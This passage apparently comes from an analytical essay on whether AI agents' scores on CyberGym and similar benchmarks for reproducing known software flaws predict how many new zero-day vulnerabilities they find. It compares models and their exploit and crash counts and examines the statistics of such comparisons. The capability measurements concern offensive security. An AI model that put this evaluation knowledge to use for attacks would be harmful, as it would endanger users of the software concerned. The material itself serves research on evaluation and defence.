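The rate also depends on the age of the code. Most of the 724 inputs that crashed a patched program but not the latest version point to flaws that repairs or other changes removed in between. Some of these flaws would have been zero-days to someone testing the code when it was new. The 35 inputs that still worked included about four for each distinct flaw. At that ratio, the 724 would represent nearly 190 flaws, or one for every 145 runs. This estimate is very rough and includes the incomplete patches, but it suggests that agents ran into unintended flaws far more often than the count of nine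 implies.

### Shared skill or lucky crashes

The types of flaw somewhat support the idea that the finds were accidents. Of the 34 zero-days from CyberGym's tests and the deliberate search, 13 were null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing. Only eight of the benchmark's 1,507 known flaws show up as this type. Another 11 of the zero-days were stack overflows, which often happen when deeply nested data make a program call its own functions until it runs out of space. Both types usually crash a program without giving an attacker control.

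An agent that feeds malformed files to a program could plausibly trigger such flaws without understanding them. But Wang and colleagues report the types only for all 34 zero-days combined, so the nine found by accident could have a different mix of types.

The age of the nine flaws suggests that trying many inputs is not enough to find them. Fuzzers try far more inputs than an agent can in 100 steps, so they should otherwise have found these flaws first. An agent that reads the code can write a file that is valid except for one odd feature, which can get past checks that stop most random inputs. Even an accidental crash deep inside a program may therefore depend on the skill that reproduction tests measure.

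Heelan's result is better evidence that reproducing known flaws and finding new ones share a mechanism. The new flaw involved the same user record as the old one, and o3's report explained how two connections could interfere with each other. A model that can track when a program frees a piece of memory, and what may still be using it, can apply that ability to either flaw. But this is a single find, the model had been told what type of flaw to look for, and a person had to pick out the correct report from many wrong ones.

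The cases suggest that reproducing known vulnerabilities and finding new ones require some of the same skills, such as reading code and building inputs that reach deep into a program. The number of new flaws that agents find by accident also depends on how many the code contains. In CyberGym, the agents did not have to recognise that a crash was new, because the researchers checked this afterwards. The nine zero-days therefore support the claim that agents able to reproduce some known flaws can also trigger some unknown ones, but they don't establish that an agent with a higher reproduction score will find more.

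A better agent could produce fewer accidental finds on the same tasks, because a run that is scored as reproducing the known flaw cannot also count as a crash of the patched program. The models that Wang and colleagues tested reproduced at most 22% of the flaws, so many of their runs could have ended in such a crash. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so at most 14.4% of its runs could have ended in one.

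A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give one group of agents the correct description of a known flaw and another group a description of a flaw no longer in the code, then compare the zero-days each group triggers. If both groups found the same number, scattered across the program, the known flaw would have served mainly as a reason to keep trying inputs. If the first group found more, and found them close to the known flaw, reproducing it would have helped reveal the others.

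## Whether reproduction scores have tracked discovery across models

Few models with published scores on reproducing known vulnerabilities have also been compared on how many new ones they find in the same search. CyberGym made the earliest such comparison, using two models it had already scored.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 projects

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. The agents received no vulnerability descriptions, as at CyberGym's Level 0, but any new flaw counted as a success. Both models used the OpenHands agent software, and GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort.

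GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which Wang and colleagues traced to seven distinct zero-days. GPT-5 caused 56, which they traced to 22. The two models had four zero-days in common, so the total was 25. When given descriptions of CyberGym's known flaws, GPT-4.1 had reproduced 9.4% of them and GPT-5 22.0%. GPT-5's reproduction score was 2.3 times as high, and it found 3.1 times as many zero-days. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities".

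Two models are too few to establish that. Even if reproduction had no connection with discovery, the model with the higher score would find more flaws half the time. With *k* models there are *k*! possible orders, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. Only one of these orders matches the order of the scores, so

probability of full agreement by chance = 1 ÷ *k*!

If reproduction scores were unrelated to discovery, ranking models by each would still give the same order by chance 1 time in 2 with two models, 1 in 6 with three and 1 in 24 with four. Researchers often call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 1 time in 20. By that standard, they would need matching rankings of at least four models.

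A bigger problem is that GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and better at most things. A translation test would probably have ranked the two models in the same order, even though translation has little to do with finding zero-days. CyberGym is useful as a proxy only if it predicts discovery better than a model's general ability or release date does. The most informative models are therefore those that CyberGym ranks differently than general ability or release date would.

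Wang and colleagues tested several such models on CyberGym. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 7.8% on the full benchmark, below the older GPT-4.1. Three models trained by other developers to fix ordinary software bugs scored 2.0% or less, despite strong results on SWE-bench, a test of that skill. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at high reasoning searched the 431 projects for flaws. If the lower-scoring models had also searched them and found fewer flaws than GPT-4.1, the case for using CyberGym as a proxy for discovery would be much stronger.

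High reasoning effort also takes more computing, which may have raised both GPT-5's score and its number of discoveries. Wang and colleagues do not give the cost of each model's search, so discoveries per dollar cannot be compared. The two CyberGym scores also come from different sets of tasks, because GPT-5 with high reasoning attempted only the random subset of 300 tasks. This difference probably matters little, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.7% on the subset and 17.9% on the full benchmark.

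GPT-5, the stronger model, missed three of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found. The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many flaws there were to find. If every flaw were equally easy to find, GPT-5 would have found about the same share of all the flaws as it did of GPT-4.1's, which was four of seven, or 57%. GPT-5 found 22 flaws, so the total would be about 39, of which GPT-4.1 found 18%. Both models are more likely to find the easy flaws, so the true total is probably higher.

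This search was also unusually similar to the benchmark. It used the same fuzzing service, the same kind of harness and the same agent software, and it counted only flaws that sanitizers can detect. Reproduction scores should predict discovery here if they do anywhere. The result is much weaker evidence about browsers, websites or programs without a ready-made harness.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

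Anthropic reported CyberGym scores of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two models on a test where they must find flaws themselves. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash they produce, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where the agent takes complete control of what the program does next.

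Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, while Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at these two tiers. That is 2.2 to 2.4 times as many as Opus 4.6 if the tier 1 figure excludes crashes that reached tier 2, and 3.4 to 4.0 times as many if it includes them. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview had a handful of crashes at tiers 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs.

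The two lowest tiers come closest to measuring discovery, because the higher ones also require skill at exploitation. But even basic crashes include duplicates and previously reported flaws. In Wang and colleagues' search, GPT-5 produced about two and a half crashes for every distinct zero-day.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's crash counts on the same test were in the same range as Opus 4.6's, and its CyberGym score of 65% was almost the same. This is consistent with CyberGym predicting discovery, but similar general ability could also explain it.

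The gap was much larger in Anthropic's Firefox test, where the models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose 1.25-fold, low-tier crashes at least 2.2-fold, and Firefox exploits about 90-fold. The Firefox figure doesn't measure how well the models find flaws, because both worked from the same list of flaws. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding them. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent Mozilla from its work with that model were real.

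A single power law relating reproduction scores to crash counts does not fit both the GPT and Claude results. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score rose by a factor of 2.34 and crashes by a factor of 3.5, which implies an exponent of ln 3.5 ÷ ln 2.34, or about 1.5. With that exponent, Mythos Preview would have produced about 1.4 times as many crashes as Opus 4.6, but it produced at least 2.2 times as many.

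A percentage has little room to grow near 100, so it may be fairer to compare odds (successes divided by failures). With odds, the same calculation predicts 3.1 times as many crashes, or 2.0 times as many if Opus 4.6's score was 74%, the later figure that Epoch AI uses instead of 66.6%. The prediction depends heavily on the scale and on which published score is right. The two tests also counted crashes on different sets of entry points, so even a good match would have been weak support for the curve.

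Carlini and colleagues also describe open-ended hunts by Mythos Preview. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic used the same simple agent software as in its earlier hunts, so it could easily have compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, but its account of the OpenBSD hunt covers only Mythos Preview.

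### Differences that a nearly full benchmark hides

The highest achievable score on CyberGym is below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the true limit is below 95%. The instructions do not make clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw and no other. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic found that leading models can crash the program in at least 95% of tasks when any flaw counts.

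A model with a modest published score can also be close to a benchmark's limit. Anthropic wrote that in late 2025 it noticed Claude Opus 4.5 was "close to solving all tasks in CyberGym", although the model's reported score was 51% with one attempt per task. Anthropic may have been counting tasks that the model could solve in several attempts. It then looked for a harder and more realistic test, which led to its work on Firefox.

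GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on CyberGym, at 81.8% and 83.1%. Epoch AI compared them more broadly with the Cyber-ECI, an index it built from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). These intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

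Some of the earlier disagreement about the two models came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, from the stronger one that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Evaluators had run some benchmarks only on the early version.

The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploit development, so a seven-month lead on it does not imply an equal lead in discovery. Two of the benchmarks behind Mythos Preview's high position start from known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on both.

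The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The agent gets the patch and a vulnerable copy of the engine, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. The benchmark checks for 16 abilities, such as reading memory that should be off limits. The most advanced is arbitrary code execution, or running any code the attacker chooses inside the engine. Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent the records to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results.

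Every model could reach or trigger the given flaws, so a test that checked only for a crash would have shown little difference between them. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard agent software, though one did on two flaws with proprietary software.

In ExploitGym, the second benchmark, an agent has two hours to gain control of the program, with some defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15, while *ExploitGym* reports 120 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's score was more than ten times Opus 4.6's on this benchmark, but only 1.25 times as high on CyberGym.

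The ExploitGym runs also offer weak evidence about discovery. Agents sometimes gained control through a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview did this on 69 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 21, a ratio of 3.3. This is much closer to the ratio of their crash counts on OSS-Fuzz projects than to the tenfold gap in exploits of the intended flaw. But the targets are old software versions, so many of the other flaws may also have been public already.

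Cheng and colleagues also used SCONE-bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency. The 12 cases came from thefts reported after all the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model. A few valuable contracts can largely determine such a total, so it is a poor measure of how many more flaws a model finds.

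A small gain near the top of a scale can represent as large a cut in failures as a bigger gain lower down. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber outscored GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points on CyberGym (85.6% against 81.8%), 6.7 on SEC-bench Pro (69.8% against 63.1%) and 13.6 on ExploitGym (39.5% against 25.95%). The cyber model had 5% more successes on CyberGym and 52% more on ExploitGym, but it had 21% fewer failures on CyberGym and 18% fewer on each of the other two.

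Harder benchmarks also saturate. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after Cheng and colleagues presented it as a benchmark that could still distinguish between models. If a later model finds more flaws than Astra, ExploitBench scores will not have predicted the difference, because no model can score higher than Astra did.

### Firefox, curl and Project Glasswing

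Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it also looked at public vulnerability records. It counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May.

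This increase came as a model with a higher CyberGym score arrived, but spending also rose, with Project Glasswing offering up to $100 million in API credits. A count 262% above the baseline is 3.6 times the baseline, so if yield grows in proportion to spending, an older model could have produced the same increase with 3.6 times the budget. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It adds that the security company AISLE claims even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a whole codebase.

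The results from curl suggest a smaller advance. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The curl maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. But the earlier scanners may have left few flaws to find, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

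The Firefox results have the same problem. Opus 4.6's search contributed to the 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla early in 2026, and GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 that Mozilla rated high in severity. The smaller total doesn't mean that GPT-6 Cyber was worse at discovery, because the first total isn't limited to high-severity flaws and Mozilla had fixed many of the easier ones by the time GPT-6 Cyber searched the code. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer quoted by Help Net Security, said that GPT-6 Cyber found new flaws even after "further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models".

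A better model may also improve the quality of findings more than their number. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. It attributes the low false-alarm rate partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. If so, reproduction scores may better predict the share of a model's reports that are correct than the number of flaws it notices.

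### Six comparisons and their weaknesses

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test allows another comparison, between Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. In a later version of the results, Epoch AI gives crash rates of 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 80% for Mythos 5. Both are far above the roughly 9% implied by Mythos Preview's 595 low-tier crashes, so the set-up or the counting method must have changed. On CyberGym, Mythos 5 scored less than a point above Mythos Preview.

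OpenAI's models also have results on ExploitGym, from searches of the Linux kernel, and on a new test of attacks on websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3% on the website test and GPT-6 Astra 32%. Recall normally means the share of the listed flaws that a model finds, so this test is closer to measuring rediscovery than to counting zero-days.

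| Models | Score on known flaws | Result of the search | Search budget | Agent software | Safeguards | Who ran the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | CyberGym: 9.4%, 22.0% | Zero-days: 7, 22 | Not stated, but more reasoning for GPT-5 | OpenHands for both | Not stated | Wang and colleagues |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | CyberGym: 66.6%, 83.1% | Low-tier crashes: about 250–275, 595 | One run per entry point | Anthropic's internal test | Unclear | Anthropic |
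| Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | CyberGym: 83.1%, 83.8% | Crash rate: 76.7%, 80% | Unclear | Anthropic's internal test | Unclear | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitGym: 39.5%, 30.3% | Kernel root exploits: 24, 166 | Not stated for the first, $513,690 for the second | OpenAI's pipeline, still in development | Looser for the cyber model | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym: 30.3%, 48.5% | Kernel root exploits: 166, 948 | $513,690, $1,213,430 | OpenAI's pipeline | Looser for the cyber model | OpenAI |
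| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym: 42.4%, 48.5% | Recall of web flaws: 32%, 40.3% | Unclear | Unclear | Looser for the cyber model | OpenAI |

In five of the six comparisons, the model with the higher score also did better in the search. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, at least five of the six would agree about 11% of the time, but they are not independent because several models appear twice. The later model also usually has more general ability, which makes agreement likely even if the benchmark measures nothing specific to discovery.

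The comparisons also measure different things. Only the first three use reproduction scores, and only the first counts confirmed zero-days. The kernel results count exploits, so they combine discovery with the skill that ExploitGym tests. A model could therefore do better on both the kernel work and ExploitGym without being any better at finding flaws.

The exception is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym but produced about seven times as many kernel exploits. OpenAI was still developing its pipeline between the two runs, and better agent software could have made up for a weaker model. The ExploitGym scores may not be comparable either. *ExploitGym* reports 120 successes for GPT-5.5 (13.4% of its tasks), while OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model. If a change of set-up can nearly double a score, a nine-point difference between scores that OpenAI announced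 months apart may be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

Unequal budgets can create a correlation between reproduction scores and discoveries even when the models are equally good at discovery, for example when a developer spends more on a search with its newest model. They can also hide a real difference if the weaker model gets more time or attempts. Anthropic's first OSS-Fuzz comparison avoids part of this problem by giving each model one run per entry point, but a single run can cost more with one model than another.

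Safeguards can greatly lower a model's score because a refused task counts as a failure, whatever the model's ability. On another OpenAI test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while The Tribune reports that GPT-6 Astra refused all of them under the access terms for defenders. If a model often refuses both benchmark tasks and requests to search for new vulnerabilities, it will do badly at both, and its benchmark scores will seem to predict discovery even though they partly reflect refusals. If the safeguards apply only to the benchmark, a model that is good at finding new vulnerabilities may get a low score.

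The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this problem by switching the safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher on ExploitGym. AISI is independent of the company that developed both models, but its test measures whether an agent can take over a network, which may depend on weak settings and stolen passwords as well as new flaws in code.

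Every search in the table comes from the developer of the models or the developers of the benchmark, and they choose which comparisons to publish. A company has more reason to announce a search when its new model beats the old one, so there may be unpublished cases in which the model with the higher score found fewer flaws.

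## What repeatability is worth and what it costs

Nobody can rerun OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel and expect the same result, because maintainers have patched some of the flaws and others are now public. A CyberGym score is easier to check, because anyone with about $3,000 to spend on a model can give it the same tasks and compare its score with the published ones.

### What a fixed list of flaws makes possible

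CyberGym tests every model on the same 1,507 flaws, so a model can't score higher just because it had easier software to search. The testers also know how many flaws there are to reproduce. Scoring is automatic, and at about $2 per task they can afford to repeat the test when they change a model or its agent software.

With a known number of tasks, testers can also calculate sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of flaws. For a score *r* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin is

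margin = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*).

A score of 22% has a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points on 1,507 tasks and 4.7 points on 300. GPT-5 scored 22.0% on the 300-task subset, so its success rate on flaws of this kind could plausibly be between 17% and 27%.

Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning, reproduced 58 flaws on the same subset (19.3%), while GPT-5 reproduced 66. If the two models had attempted separate sets of 300 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 6.5 points, far more than GPT-5's lead of 2.7. Because they attempted the same tasks, a tester can look only at those where one model succeeded and the other failed. If there were only 40 such tasks, for example, the margin would fall to about 4.1 points. GPT-5's lead would still be too small to count as established, but testing both models on the same tasks makes smaller differences detectable.

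The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent. But 103 of CyberGym's tasks come from binutils, a set of tools for compiled programs, and 88 come from Ghostscript, which reads PostScript and PDF files. A model that handles the PDF format well may do better on many of the Ghostscript tasks. If results within each project had a correlation of 0.05, the margin on the full benchmark would grow from 2.1 points to about 3.4. Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores so that every project counted equally, and their conclusions stayed the same.

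Automatic scoring can also leave out useful work. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues counted a crash of the patched program as a second kind of success, since it might come from a new flaw or an incomplete patch. GPT-4.1 caused such a crash on 1.3% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 2.2%. The later version of the benchmark counts only reproduction of the intended flaw. This makes the score easier to interpret, but agents no longer get credit for finding anything else.

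### Counting discoveries

When testers search for new flaws, they don't know how many exist, and the code keeps changing. Maintainers had already fixed ten of Wang and colleagues' zero-days when the paper appeared. A flaw is no longer new once someone reports it, so a later model searching the same projects has a different set of flaws to find. A tester could keep the old versions of the code, but the flaws in them would soon become public, and the search would then test whether a model can rediscover known flaws.

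Discovery counts are also less precise than reproduction scores. If finds are rare and independent, a count of *N* flaws has a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √*N*. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days in the search of 431 projects, so the margin is about nine, or 42% of the count. A reproduction score of 22% on 1,507 tasks has a margin of less than 10% of the score. A search would have to find about 425 zero-days to be as precise, and few find that many.

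Even so, the search showed a clear difference between the two models. GPT-5 found 18 flaws that GPT-4.1 missed, and GPT-4.1 found three that GPT-5 missed. If the models were equally good, each of these 21 flaws would be equally likely to be found by either model, and a split this uneven would happen only about 0.15% of the time. Flaws in the same project may not be independent, which weakens this result somewhat. Comparing models on the same targets at the same time is therefore informative, but nobody can add a newer model later on equal terms.

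The rough estimate of 39 findable flaws came from the four that both models found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake: they mark one catch, put it back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. The simple calculation tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use a corrected version. For two searches that find *a* and *b* flaws with *m* in common,

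total = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1 = 8 × 23 ÷ 5 − 1 = 35.8.

This suggests there were about 36 findable flaws, of which the two models together found 25. The standard error is about eight, so a total of 50 would also fit the data.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is false. It also assumes that the two searches are independent, but both models used the same agent software and instructions and may have focused on the same suspicious code. Both problems increase the overlap between the two sets of findings, which makes the estimate too low.

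The error can be very large. Suppose the projects contained 20 easy flaws and 200 hard ones. Suppose also that GPT-4.1 had a 30% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.5% chance of finding each hard one, while GPT-5's chances were 80% and 3%. On average, GPT-4.1 would find seven flaws and GPT-5 would find 22, with about five in common. These figures nearly match the real results, but they give an estimate of about 30 flaws when the true total is 220. The estimate of 36 is therefore more like a minimum than a replacement for the known total in a reproduction test. It also excludes any flaw that the harnesses can't reach or the sanitizers can't detect.

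### Thirty runs of 24 hours

Fuzzing researchers had already faced the problem of comparing tools that search at random. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers and found that none carried out every step of a sound evaluation. They also tested AFL, a widely used fuzzer, against AFLFast, a modified version of it.

Klees and colleagues found that the result of comparing two fuzzers could depend on when the test stopped. On a program called nm, AFL was significantly ahead of AFLFast after six hours but behind after 24. On gif2png, which converts images, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. By 24 hours, AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. Eleven of the 32 papers they reviewed had used time limits of less than five or six hours. Results also vary between runs of the same fuzzer, so Klees and colleagues compared medians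 over 30 runs.

In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues cite fuzzing research as recommending 30 runs of 24 hours each. One reason they give for preferring reproduction tests is that this could be "prohibitively expensive" for AI agents. But 30 runs is not a firm rule. According to *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, Klees and colleagues proposed 24 hours and a sufficient number of runs, and used 30 themselves. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) treats 30 as Klees and colleagues' recommendation, but none of the studies it lists had used that many.

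Fewer runs may be enough for some comparisons. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports that five runs led to much the same conclusions about fuzzers as 20. Longer runs may still be necessary, since even 47 hours was too short for HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text.

The cost of repeating a search with AI agents depends on the target. The 431-project search covered 1,748 harnesses. At $2 per harness, one pass would cost about $3,500 and 30 passes about $105,000. At $36.59 per harness, the average cost of GPT-5.6's CyberBinGym runs without the patched program, 30 passes would cost about $1.9 million. A large developer could afford that, since OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its October kernel search. Repeating the kernel search 30 times would cost more than $36 million. Running CyberGym's 300-task subset 30 times would cost about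 $18,000.

### Code coverage as a stand-in for bugs

Because bugs are rare, fuzzing researchers often compare tools by code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code each tool runs. Coverage is easy to measure again, and a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Like a reproduction score, coverage is a repeatable measurement that stands in for discovery.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested how well coverage does this. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination, which took about 13 years of processor time. They measured coverage by counting branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision, and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare branches covered with bugs found. This correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order,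 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Coverage and bug-finding had an average correlation of 0.91. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by each measure, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. In a list of ten, that corresponds to a typical difference of about three places. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with better coverage was worse at finding bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them, depending on the measures used.

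Both results can be true because they measure different things. The 0.91 largely reflects the pattern within a run, where a fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code. The 0.50 comes from comparing different fuzzers at the end of their runs. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but the tallest child in a class may not know the most words.

Reproduction scores and discoveries have both risen over successive model generations, which resembles the pattern behind the 0.91. A developer choosing between two models released in the same month needs both measures to rank them in the same order, and a strong shared trend doesn't guarantee that.

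In CyberGym's first version, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agent programs and recorded both reproductions and crashes of patched programs. OpenHands reproduced the most flaws, but two agents designed for security contests, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, caused more crashes of patched programs. These crashes occurred in less than 3% of tasks, and many did not come from zero-days. Still, the results suggest that the best agent software for reproducing a described flaw may not be the best for triggering others.

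Part of the disagreement in fuzzer rankings may come from the bug counts. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, tested this by repeatedly splitting a set of programs into random halves and ranking the fuzzers on each half. They used the 2022 study's data from Google's FuzzBench platform and new runs on Magma, a benchmark with 138 known bugs placed in newer versions of programs.

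| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on one half of the programs predicted its bug ranking on the other half better than its bug ranking on the first half did. On Magma, the two predicted it about equally well. When Madadi and colleagues compared single programs instead of halves, bug rankings on FuzzBench had an average agreement of 0.07, so a fuzzer's success on one program gave almost no indication of its success on another.

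The result of a search for new vulnerabilities depends heavily on which rare bugs happen to be in the code, so a repeatable proxy such as a reproduction score can predict the next search's result better than the last search's result does. If a model with a high CyberGym score finds little in a single project such as curl, the score may be a poor guide to discovery, or the project may be a poor test.

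The fuzzing precedent doesn't establish that CyberGym is this good a proxy for discovery. Böhme and colleagues measured coverage and bugs in the same runs on the same programs, while CyberGym's known flaws are in older code and come with descriptions, so results on reproduction could agree less well with results on discovery. On the other hand, six of the ten fuzzers were AFL or based on it, and similar tools are hard to rank. Language models several generations apart may be easier to rank.

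A similar experiment with AI agents would not be especially expensive to run. Testing ten models 20 times on each of 24 programs would take 4,800 runs, which would cost about $9,600 at $2 each or $176,000 at $36.59 each. Identifying the bugs could take much more work. Böhme and colleagues' fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which software sorted into 409 groups and two engineers then reduced to 235 distinct bugs. In seven of the 24 programs, no fuzzer found anything, even though the researchers had chosen versions known to contain many bugs.

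### Scores near the ceiling

As agents improve, a fixed list of tasks becomes less useful for comparing them. Suppose one model's odds of success on any task are 1.5 times another's. The stronger model would score 27% when the weaker one scores 20%, but only 95% when the weaker one scores 93%. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on that two-point difference would be nearly four points, so the test would probably not detect it. With all 1,507 tasks, the margin would be about 1.7 points, only slightly less than the difference.

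Faulty tasks make this worse. Six of the 150 descriptions that Wang and colleagues checked were too vague. That is 4%, but the sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be between 1.5% and 8.5%, or 22 to 128 tasks in the full benchmark. If agents always failed these tasks, the highest possible score would be between 91.5% and 98.5%. That seven-point range is wider than the gap between TrendAI's 97% and the previous leader's 93.2%. An agent can also pass a vaguely described task by luck, when the crash it causes happens to come from the intended flaw, so a few extra points near the ceiling may come partly from luck.

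When everyone knows the tasks, developers can also prepare for them. TrendAI says its system draws on more than 15,500 stored exploit seeds, or starting inputs, from over 180 projects, while CyberGym covers 188 projects. Nearly a third of the system's exploits involved no AI. The limits on each task also differ. NSFOCUS, another security company, allowed its system 4.5 hours per task by default, while Wang and colleagues allowed 100 steps.

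Easy reruns can inflate scores even without special preparation. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions of its agent software, each with a true success rate of 22%, and reports only the best result. Chance alone could raise the reported score by up to about 1.6 points on the full benchmark and 3.7 points on the subset. Another run of the chosen version would probably score lower.

### Published flaws in training data

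Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by splitting the tasks according to whether each flaw became public before or after a model's training cutoff. A model that relied on memory should do better on flaws made public before the cutoff.

| Model | Flaws public before the cutoff | Flaws public after the cutoff | Fisher's exact test, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | 0.87 |
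| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | 0.77 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal. All four values are above 0.1, and three of the models did slightly better on the newer flaws. Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant sign of contamination. They also argue that remembering published code isn't enough, because an agent still has to work out an input that triggers the flaw, and the reasoning for that is not public.

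The test could have missed a large effect, though. GPT-4.1 reproduced 133 of the older flaws and eight of the newer ones, and its success rate was 4.1 percentage points higher on the older flaws. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 1 point higher on the newer flaws to 7 points higher on the older ones. A 7-point advantage would account for about three quarters of GPT-4.1's success rate on the older flaws.

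If GPT-4.1's true rates were 9.7% and 5.6%, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. The researchers would have needed about 460 newer flaws, instead of 142, to detect that difference 80% of the time. With 142, the true rate on newer flaws would have had to be about 3.3% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is therefore good evidence against memory explaining nearly all of GPT-4.1's score, but weak evidence against memory explaining a third of it.

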